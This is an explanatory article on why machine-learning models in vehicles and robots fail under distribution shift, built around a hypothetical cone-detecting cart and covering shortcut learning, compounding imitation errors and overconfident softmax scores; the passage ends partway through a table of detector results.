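# Why models trained on narrow data fail on inputs they never saw, and how such gaps are found in vehicles and robots before deployment

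## What happens when a vehicle trained only on cones meets a person?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of explicit rules. To build a program that recognises traffic cones, engineers collect thousands of pictures, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. Robotaxis, driver-assistance systems, delivery robots and warehouse machines all depend on such models.

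Training examples come from a limited range of places, seasons, cameras and objects, but the finished machine encounters things outside that range. Researchers call any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use a distribution shift. Such a shift makes a spam filter let some junk through, but in a vehicle or robot the wrong answer causes a movement, usually before a person can check it.

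Real robotaxis combine many models and sensors, which makes their mistakes hard to follow. This section uses a much simpler, hypothetical cart, and its numbers are illustrative.

### The cone cart

A small electric cart carries tools around a yard. Its developers mount a camera on it and collect 10,000 images, 5,000 with a cone ahead and 5,000 with clear road. They use the images to train a closed-set classifier, which must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, in this case "cone" or "clear". A separate program, the planner, chooses the path and speed. If the label is "cone", the planner slows the cart a little and steers around the object with 20 centimetres to spare, since cones don't move and brushing against one does no harm. If the label is "clear", it drives straight on at 3 metres per second.

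A person steps in front of the cart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages (sense, understand, decide, act), which makes the error easy to trace. The camera captures a sharp picture of the person. The classifier turns the picture into two scores that sum to one and passes on the class with the higher score.

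Suppose the model classifies the person as a cone. The planner places a cone-sized obstacle where the person is standing and plots a curve around it, which the cart follows accurately. The cart passes a hand's length from someone who stands still, but it pushes into anyone who takes half a step to the side or is wider than a cone.

Suppose instead that the class is "clear". The planner then has no obstacle to avoid, so the cart continues at 3 metres per second and hits the person. In both cases the camera, planner, motor and steering worked as designed.

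The classifier has two labels, and neither means "unknown". A score of 0.5 for each would come closest, but the planner would still receive one of the two labels. In practice, classifiers often give one label a score close to 1 even when the image is unfamiliar.

### What the cart learned from, and what it was for

The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples came from, along with how often each occurs. For the cart, it is half cones and half clear road, all in one yard and in whatever weather there was on the days the developers took pictures. An input of a kind that is rare or absent in this distribution, such as the person, is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

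Training also needs an objective, a quantity to make as small or as large as possible. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the usual one for a classifier: an error L counts 0 when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. Training then looks for the model f with the lowest average error over the n examples,

R(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

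where each x is an image and each y its correct label. (Developers normally minimise a smoother stand-in for this count.) Every term in the cart's sum concerns a cone or a stretch of clear road. None concerns a person, so no way of labelling people, however dangerous, adds anything to the total. The planner has an objective of its own, for instance a cost for lost time plus a cost for coming close to obstacles, and that can be wrong even when the labels are right.

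Two training methods that don't need labels, imitation learning and reinforcement learning, would leave the same gap. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert. An operator drives the cart around cones for a few weeks, and the model learns to produce the steering angle the operator chose for each image. If nobody walked in front of the operator, the recordings contain no example of braking for a person. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for them, and training adjusts its policy (the rule that turns a situation into an action) to increase the total reward. The cart might gain a point for every metre it covers and lose ten for every cone it touches. This training would probably happen in a simulator, because, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out, trial and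 error with real machines can wreck them or hurt people. If the simulator has no people in it, the model never loses points for hitting one.

The cart described so far is a modular system, in which separate components pass each other results that an engineer can read. An end-to-end system replaces most of those components with a single model, which developers train as a whole to turn camera images into steering and speed. Such a model need not have a list of classes, so it may never label a person a cone. But it still outputs a steering angle and a speed for every image, and the training data constrain that output for a person no better than they constrained the modular cart's label. Accidents are also harder to diagnose without a label, because engineers lose the log entry that would have shown the person classified as a cone.

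Developers specify the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend a system to operate. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), and they can differ from what the training data cover. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the detector's ODD, unlike a Chinese sign, but the model may not learn it from only a few training images. The model can also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings the developers chose, even if the data are adequate.

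If the cart's ODD is "the yard, in daylight, when dry", a person walking through the yard is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. This combination is dangerous because the developers have promised safe operation in a situation for which the model has no examples. They could rewrite the ODD as "the yard, with no people in it". This might change who is to blame, but the cart would behave as before, because nothing on board checks whether people are present. Developers of a vehicle with full automation everywhere ("level 5" on the industry's scale) cannot exclude people this way, because its ODD has no restrictions.

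### Three kinds of shift

A person is a new kind of object to a cart trained only on cones. Vehicles also meet familiar objects that look different or that call for new behaviour. The right response depends on which of these has happened.

A cone looks different at dusk, under snow or on its side, but the cart should still label it a cone. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. In driving, weather and light are the obvious causes. Hodge and colleagues add others, such as a camera mounting that has worn and begun to vibrate, or a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

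Covariate shift should do no harm to a model that has the true relation between its inputs and outputs. Amos Storkey makes this argument in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. His example is a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but it does not change the risk that goes with a given habit, so a model that has the true relation between the two needs no correction. The cart's classifier has only an approximation of what makes something a cone, fitted to daylight pictures, and nobody has checked that approximation at dusk.

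When a model meets a kind of object it was not trained on, it should not assign the object to any of its known classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives the example of a driving model trained on cars in sunshine, which should still recognise cars in snow but should reject a deer. Many authors call the appearance of a new class semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats it as a separate axis from covariate shift, in which known classes appear under new conditions. For a cart trained only on cones in daylight, a person at noon is a semantic shift, a cone at midnight is a covariate shift, and a person at midnight is both. After rejecting an input, a moving machine still has to slow down, stop or do something else.

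**Familiar objects that call for new behaviour.** The owners move the cart to a second yard, where a cone marks where vehicles must stop and wait. The cone looks the same and the label "cone" is still correct, but steering around it is now wrong. If y stands for the right action instead of the right label, P(y|x) has changed while P(x) has not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and consider it the hardest of the main types of shift that researchers have tackled.

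Tech Brew (2026) reported a related problem on real roads, where Waymo's robotaxis had trouble navigating around school buses, and noted that such situations are too common to count as edge cases. An American driver may pass a parked school bus but has to stop for one that is letting children off, so a vehicle can identify the bus correctly and still do the wrong thing.

Amodei and colleagues illustrate both problems with an imaginary cleaning robot that moves from a factory to an office. It uses the harsh chemicals that worked on the factory floor. It also tries to wash a pet with soap, because it has never seen one before.

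Researchers use the technical names less consistently than the definitions above suggest, so the plain descriptions are safer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues complained in 2012 that authors used different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas, and this still happens. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) puts new classes under "concept/semantic shift", while Hodge and colleagues call the arrival of a new class a label shift.

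### Why a high test score does not help

Before deploying the cart, the developers test the model in the usual way. They hold back 2,000 of the 10,000 images, train the model on the other 8,000, and count its errors on the 2,000. If the model makes four errors, its accuracy is 99.8%.

Measuring a model's error on test images is legitimate because, as the number of images grows, the average error on them approaches the average error over the whole distribution they came from. But Tamang and colleagues explain that this result applies to a deployed model only if the situations it encounters follow the same distribution. Developers often assume that they do, which is called the closed-world assumption.

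Two carts can label all 2,000 test images identically and both score 99.8%, even if one labels every person "cone" and the other labels every person "clear", because the test contains no people. Two carts that differ only in how they handle dusk will also get the same score if all the pictures were taken in the middle of the day. The test misses the problem in the second yard for a different reason. It only checks labels, and the cart may label everything there correctly and still fail. A low score would have been a good reason to keep the cart indoors, but a high score is no evidence that it can handle any of the three shifts.

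Testing on more images from the same yard would only make the 99.8% figure more precise. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels driving data, told Tech Brew that many carmakers have learned that the accuracy they need is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%, or about one error in 33,000 instead of one in 1,000. Higher accuracy is useful, but a test on the same kind of images still includes no people.

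Statisticians can correct a test score for a change in how common each kind of input is. If p₀(x) is how common an input was in the training data and p\*(x) is how common it is in use, they weight each test image by p\*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose a tenth of the cart's pictures show dusk, but the cart will spend half its working time in it. Each dusk picture then counts five times (0.5/0.1) and each daylight picture about 0.56 times (0.5/0.9), and the weighted score estimates performance under the new mix. This fails for the person because p₀(x) is zero, so there is no picture to weight and the ratio is undefined. Even when p₀(x) is above zero, Amodei and colleagues warn, the estimate becomes very unstable unless the two distributions are close. The method also assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same, which nobody can test without correct labels from the new situation.

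Andreas Geiger's team built Fail2Drive, a benchmark of unfamiliar driving scenes. Geiger told Futurism that most driving models are evaluated on the same scenarios they were trained on, even where the exact data differ. He said that an apparently strong result "may just be strong memorization."

### From a statistical nuisance to a safety problem

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000. A 2006 workshop at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference covered learning when training and test inputs have different distributions, and a 2009 book grew out of it. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the book was the first to use the term "dataset shift", meaning any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Its editors observed that textbook methods assumed the training and test distributions were identical.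 They opened with the example of a spam filter that took years to develop, during which time the spam changed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems in AI safety. The researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wanted to discuss accidents with machine-learning systems in terms that engineers could test. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also listed distributional shift as a safety problem and credited the 2009 book.

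Amodei and colleagues largely borrowed their mathematics, but they wanted more than accuracy. They wanted a model that often performs well on the new distribution and can also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. They were especially worried about failures that give no warning. A vehicle may have a safety check that depends on a trained model, such as their example, "does my visual system believe this route is clear?" The cone cart's only check of this kind is the label "clear."

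## Why do the training examples not settle what the model does elsewhere?

Low error on many training examples guarantees, with high probability, low error on new examples from the same distribution. Learning theorists have worked out fairly precisely what it would take to extend that guarantee to a different distribution.

### How much error a new place can add

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on the error of a model f in a new place, for models that answer a yes-or-no question. Slightly simplified, it is

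R(f, new) ≤ R(f, old) + ½ d(old, new) + λ.

R(f, old) is the model's average error on the training distribution, and R(f, new) is its average error on the new one. The term λ measures how well any single rule could serve both places. Among all the rules the model could represent, take the one whose errors in the two places have the smallest sum. That sum is λ. (The full version has a further term, because developers can only estimate the distance d from a limited number of images.)

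Any two rules the model could represent give different answers on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair of rules can produce. Differences between the places that could never affect the model's answers therefore do not affect d.

To prove the bound, let g be the rule with the lowest total error across the two places. f can be wrong in the new place only where g is wrong or where f and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the old place by at most ½d. f and g can disagree in the old place only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors. f's error in the new place is therefore at most its old error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of g's errors in the two places.

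None of the cart's labels is right for a person, so suppose the developers have renamed them "blocked" and "clear". The model's error in the old yard is 0.2%. The cart moves to a site where one image in ten shows a person and the rest look as before. A flexible model can represent two rules that agree on every old image and disagree on every image of a person, so d is 0.2. A rule that labels bare road "clear" and everything else "blocked" would make no errors at either site, so λ is 0. The limit on the model's error at the new site is 0.002 + 0.2/2 + 0 = 0.102, or 10.2%.

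A cart that labels every person "clear" has an error rate very close to that limit, and one that labels every person "blocked" has an error rate of about 0.2%. Both satisfy the bound. Because the bound allows an error on every person, it gives people no protection.

The λ term covers the second yard, where a cone marks a place to stop. The images look the same in both yards, so d is 0. But if half the images show cones, and a cone calls for a different action in each yard, any rule must be wrong about the cones in one yard or the other, so λ is at least 0.5. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, we cannot expect to find a good model for the new place by training only in the old one.

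Developers can estimate the distance between the images from the two places without labels. They mix the images and train a second classifier to tell which place each one came from. The more accurately it does this, the greater the distance. But this method requires images of the new place, and estimating λ also requires correct labels for them. Developers have neither images nor labels for a situation nobody thought of.

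### Sixteen kinds of scene, two of them labelled

The bound limits the error, but a count is needed to show where the freedom comes from. The earlier example used the labels "cone" and "clear". If the camera reduces each scene to four yes-or-no features (whether the thing ahead is orange, conical, knee-high and standing still), a cone gets four yeses and a clear road, with nothing ahead, gets four noes.

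Four features make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the training images contain two of them. A rule has to assign a label to each of the 16. The images determine two of those labels and leave the other 14 free, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit all 10,000 images without error.

Now a road worker in an orange vest stands in front of the cart. The worker is orange and still, but neither conical nor knee-high, and after a moment starts walking. Seven of the rules give these labels:

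| The rule answers "cone" if the thing ahead | Worker standing still | Worker walking |
|---|---|---|
| is orange | cone | cone |
| is conical | clear | clear |
| is knee-high | clear | clear |
| is standing still | cone | clear |
| has at least two of the four features | cone | clear |
| has all four features | clear | clear |
| has any of the four features | cone | cone |

Half of the 16,384 rules label the standing worker "cone" and the other half "clear". A quarter of all the rules, 4,096, switch from "cone" to "clear" when the worker starts to walk. A cart with one of those rules would begin to steer around the worker, then straighten and drive on at 3 metres per second.

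One labelled picture of a new kind of scene would eliminate half of these rules, while another million pictures of cones and clear road would eliminate none. With only four features, a team could collect all 14 missing kinds of scene, but with twenty features 1,048,574 kinds would be missing, and a real camera image has far more than twenty.

Reweighting the images does not help in training, just as it did not help in testing. All 16,384 rules have zero error on every image, so their weighted error is zero under any weighting and they stay tied.

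Reweighting can fail even where some data exist, because it assumes covariate shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that this assumption alone is too weak. The two distributions must also be similar, and some rule the model can represent must do well on both. The paper showed that two tasks can look identical in all the data available for training, yet reweighting greatly improves the model on one and badly damages it on the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. However, most of those examples can be unlabelled pictures from the new place, which are often much cheaper to get.

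### Which rule training tends to produce

The structure of the network and the details of the training procedure favour some of the 16,384 rules over others. Researchers call these built-in preferences the model's inductive bias. Without an inductive bias, no model could handle even a cone seen from a new angle. But the favoured rule may not be the one the developers intended.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model could learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training images. Overfitted rules work on the training images but fail on new images from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on both sets but fail on images that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all three. An ordinary test on held-back images from the same distribution therefore catches overfitting but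 cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

One demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could tell them apart in these pictures: the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People go by shape. A plain three-layer network learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

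This shortcut depended on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken it but could still have counted white pixels.

One common explanation for why the network learned location instead of shape is simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to settle on whatever feature is easiest to learn. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarizes research on this tendency: when an easy feature is enough for correct classification, networks tend to learn it instead of the features that make the object what it is. For the cart, the easy feature is probably colour, since a few orange pixels are enough to detect it, whereas a cone's outline involves many pixels at once. If so, the cart labels the worker in the orange vest "cone" and a worker in a grey coat "clear". This is a guess, because what counts as easy depends on the network,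 as the stars and moons show.

Models built for serious use also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. They also warn that enlarging a dataset does not remove opportunities for shortcuts, because large datasets have systematic biases too. In a 2025 survey, Tamang and colleagues still describe models trained to minimise average error as prone to learning spurious features.

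### Identical training, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that inductive bias often doesn't lead to one consistent shortcut that developers could find once and correct. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-back data from the training distribution.

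In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the network's starting values. On ordinary test photographs the copies performed nearly identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would handle pixelation best, so a developer could not have used them to choose a good one.

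The team also tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of those images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes and 16% of ImageNet as a whole. Part of the increase must come from ObjectNet's difficulty, since the copies got only 26% of it right and two wrong answers can differ from each other. The copies' average scores on ObjectNet hardly differed, so comparing scores alone would not have shown that they were making different mistakes.

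Copies of a larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, disagreed less often, on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs and 9% of the matching ImageNet ones. These classifiers date from 2020, so the percentages may be different for current ones. The comparison suggests that scale reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it.

Even a change of camera can reveal the differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of the versions behaved almost identically on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, they differed markedly in how their predicted probabilities related to the actual rate of disease.

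The same team distinguishes underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgement, so ignoring it would have lowered the test score, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. The cone cart's problem is underspecification, because "has all four features" fits its data exactly as well as "is orange", and training could produce either rule. If the developers retrain the cart every month, its treatment of people could change each time while its test score stays at 99.8%.

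### Copying an effect instead of its cause

A model trained by imitation can learn a kind of shortcut that an image classifier doesn't face. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. In the recordings, braking and the light go together almost perfectly, so the model can predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. When the model is driving, nobody presses the brake for it, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. A second model that cannot see the dashboard has to use the road, and it drives well.

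The model treats the light as the cause of braking, when the light comes on only because the driver has braked. Testing the model on held-back recordings cannot expose this mistake, because an expert was driving in those too, so the light still coincides with braking.

De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of models to play the video game Pong. Both models in a pair had the same structure and learned from the same demonstrations, but one also saw a small symbol on the screen showing the previous action. That model predicted the expert's moves better on recordings held back from training, but it played the game worse than the other model. The symbol was the only difference between them, so it probably caused both results.

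In an experiment in the driving environment of *Grand Theft Auto V*, a model with access to the car's recent positions had a lower prediction error on held-out data than one without (0.834 against 0.989). When driving, it covered about half the distance, needed 2.94 interventions on average instead of 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence by themselves, but the model also did worse on the other two measures.

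This result is awkward for engineers because recent positions are useful to a driver. But they also reveal what the driver was just doing, and a driver who was going straight a moment ago is usually still going straight. A model can therefore often predict the driver's action by repeating the previous one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and considers it a widespread form of causal confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused models as having low error on recordings but performing poorly once they are in control.

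De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. They train one network that can act on any chosen subset of its inputs. The recordings alone were not enough to identify the right subset, so they find it by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the model act and measuring how well it does.

### Small errors that feed on themselves

Unlike a classifier, a model that steers influences which image it receives next, so it can create its own distribution shift. Suppose the cart has learned to follow an operator's path around the cones, but it turns slightly too far and ends up half a metre to the left of anywhere the operator drove. The view from there is new to the model, so its next action is less reliable and may take the cart further off course. Researchers call this compounding error.

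*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when a model learns by imitating an expert, the bound on its expected extra penalty compared with the expert grows with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε the probability that the model makes a mistake in a situation from the expert's recordings. If the steps were independent, the expected extra penalty would be at most Tε. But one mistake can put the model in situations that the recordings don't cover, where it may be wrong at every remaining step. This can start at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and can affect up to T steps, so the bound becomes T²ε.

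With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions per second, the formula gives an upper limit of 10 wrong steps, instead of 0.1. A cart that never recovered from its first mistake would average about five wrong steps, still about 50 times 0.1. For 1,000 steps the formula gives 1,000, so it no longer rules out a mistake at every step.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traced part of the quadratic growth to the way earlier researchers measured and analysed error. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a model learns to predict the expert's action from recordings. If developers train it with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the model more when it gives the expert's action a lower probability, the number of recordings needed for a given total error grows with T, the number of steps in the task, instead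 of T². This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the model uses one policy throughout the task, and that policy is capable of matching the expert's. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not fall further behind the expert on longer tasks, once the researchers had scaled the rewards for length.

A chess program picks from a list of moves and can match an expert's choice exactly, but a steering angle can be off by a hundredth of a degree. The milder results assume a closer match than is attainable with continuous actions like steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation of one millimetre that grows by 10% per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100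 steps.

This can happen even in a stable system, where a disturbance would die away if the machine were left alone. The proof uses two possible systems that the learner cannot tell apart from its recordings. Each system has its own expert, whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilise the other. A smooth, deterministic model that copies the expert closely enough must therefore destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of this kind of system, random actions, and even no action at all, ended up with smaller errors than every model that had learned from the expert.

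The researchers constructed this as a worst case. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task. The two papers therefore give vehicle developers no general rule about how badly errors compound. Compounding may be mild for a given machine, but a low error on recordings doesn't prove this.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that models did better on their hard example if they produced several actions at once and carried them out before looking again, a technique called action chunking. They also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in errors if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the normal path and the expert keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds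 on the same result and treats it as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this growth. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from an expert's recordings can rule it out.

### Asking the expert again

The older remedy is to collect the missing examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developers first train the cart on the operator's recordings. Then they let the cart drive and record the situations it gets into. The operator marks the right action for each situation, and the developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the model, and repeat. After a few rounds, the training data include the view from half a metre too far left and the steering that leads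 back.

With this method the bound becomes uTε, where ε is the model's error in the situations it reaches by its own driving, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always get the cart back on course within a couple of steps, as when it drifts towards a cone, u might be 2, and the bound for 100 steps with ε = 0.001 is 0.2. But if even the expert cannot undo a mistake, such as hitting a person, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

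DAgger also requires an expert who is available throughout training, which Foster and colleagues note can be costly or impossible. A half-trained machine also has to drive and make mistakes so that the operator can find out where it goes. The sensible place to do this is an empty yard, where the operator will correct many bad turns around cones but never show the machine how to respond to a person.

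## Why is the model confident when it is wrong?

If a cart's training data contains no people, programming it to stop whenever its confidence falls below 0.9 rarely makes it stop for them, partly because of what the confidence score measures. The cart would be much safer if its confidence dropped whenever a person appeared, because it would then stop without having learned what people are.

### What softmax compares

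The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The largest of these numbers is the softmax confidence. With two classes, it equals 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the raw scores. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

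Softmax uses only the difference between raw scores, so scores of 12 and 2 produce the same confidence as scores of −40 and −50, even if no training image produced scores as low as the second pair. It measures how much better "cone" fits than "clear", and that difference can be large when neither fits. No part of the formula measures how closely the image resembles the training data.

Training then widens the gaps. Instead of the error count, training usually minimizes cross-entropy, which for each image is −ln(p), where p is the softmax score of the correct class. If the cart labels an image correctly with a gap of 2, the cross-entropy is 0.127. With a gap of 4 it is 0.018, and with a gap of 10 it is 0.00005. The error count is zero in all three cases, but cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training can still reduce it by widening the gaps after every label is right.

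Training can easily widen the gaps between a model's label scores by scaling up the last layer. Doubling every number in that layer doubles every gap without changing the predicted labels, even for images outside the training data. If an image of a person, which the model never saw in training, had a gap of 3 and a confidence of 0.95, doubling the gap to 6 would raise the confidence to 0.998, and the training loss wouldn't penalize this. Developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which slows the growth but doesn't make confidence depend on how similar an image is to the training data.

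### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a large family of networks built from weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

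As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the whole network computes one linear formula, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor α moves the image along a straight ray. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because the region would then have to contain the stretch in between. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. After that, the gap between the top class and any other class is αm + b, where m and b are fixed numbers. For almost every direction, m is positive, so the gap grows without limit. If m = 0.5 and b = −1, the gap is 2 at α = 6, 4 at α = 10 and 10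 at α = 22, which gives the earlier confidences of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.99995.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region. Hein and colleagues consider this very likely for any normally trained network. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the raw scores by a constant, only shifts the effect to a larger α. With a divisor of 10, the gap in the example still reaches 10, at α = 202.

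Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their scores depend on the distance to the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that far from those examples their confidence approaches an even split, which would be 0.5 for the cart. Layer normalisation also prevents the effect because it keeps the raw scores within bounds, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Transformers, the design behind many newer vision models, normally use layer normalisation.

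### A photograph of a person is not far away

The theorem explains less about the cart than it seems to. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a camera image cannot move along a ray forever, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested it on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They had to multiply random noise by a median factor of 8.1 before the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, and most of the results were no longer valid images. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, the classifier still gave 99.9% of the images a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore trigger the problem, but a camera in a yard would not record noise images like these.

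A picture of a person in the yard has the same camera, lighting and ground behind it as the training images, so most of its pixels could belong to one of them. The network's high confidence more likely comes from how it processes the pixels that differ.

The layers before the last one reduce an image to a list of numbers called features, and the last layer calculates the raw scores from them. Training shapes the features to separate cones from clear road. Suppose the cart ends up with two features, the amount of orange and the amount of upright edge above the ground. Suppose also that the gap in favour of "cone" is 5 × orange + 5 × edge − 5.

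| Image | Orange | Upright edge | Gap | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 1 | 1 | 5 | cone, 0.993 |
| Clear road | 0 | 0 | −5 | clear, 0.993 |
| Worker in an orange vest | 0.8 | 1.4 | 6 | cone, 0.998 |
| Person in a grey coat | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | cone, 0.88 |

The worker gets a higher confidence than a real cone because the worker is taller and so has more upright edge. No threshold could make the cart stop for the worker without also making it stop for every cone. A threshold of 0.9 would work for the person in the grey coat, but only by luck. Neither feature responds to faces or legs, because the model didn't need those to tell a cone from a clear road in training.

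*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the features and scores of a model trained only on familiar data can show whether its internal representation of an input is unusual, but not whether the input itself is new. Errors are therefore unavoidable when a new input has an ordinary representation, or a familiar input has an unusual one. In an example from *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), a model trained on horses but not zebras may label a zebra as a horse.

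Measurements on real photographs fit this explanation. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence averaged 0.95 on new images of its own ten classes and 0.76 on photographs of other kinds of object from a sister collection, CIFAR-100. An even split between ten classes would give 0.10. The drop shows that confidence carries some information, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 71.5% of the unfamiliar ones, even though Hein and colleagues had used weight decay.

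### Detectors can miss an object without any warning

The cart's classifier gives one label to the whole image. Vehicles generally need an object detector, which draws a box around each object and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Detectors usually produce around 1,000 candidate boxes per image and discard those that score below a threshold, which developers set to get the best results on the known classes (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025, *FindMeIfYouCan*). The detector is trained to find those classes and ignore everything else.

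An unknown object can therefore cause two kinds of error. The detector may give it a known label, or it may report nothing because every box around the object scores below the threshold. Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) warn of both errors in driving in *Detecting What Matters*. In one of their examples, a vehicle's detector labels a heavy metal object as trash, so the vehicle drives on. A missed object is harder to guard against because the planner receives the same output as for an empty road, with no low score to react to.

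Montoya and colleagues measured both errors on photographs that contained none of the detectors' known classes. They counted an object as found only if a box overlapped it enough. The last column of the table shows the objects that were not found.

| Detector | Training images | Unknown objects | Given a known label | Missed or badly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (VOS version) | everyday objects | similar to known classes | 50% | 50% |
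| Faster R-CNN (VOS version) | everyday objects | less similar | 23% | 77% |
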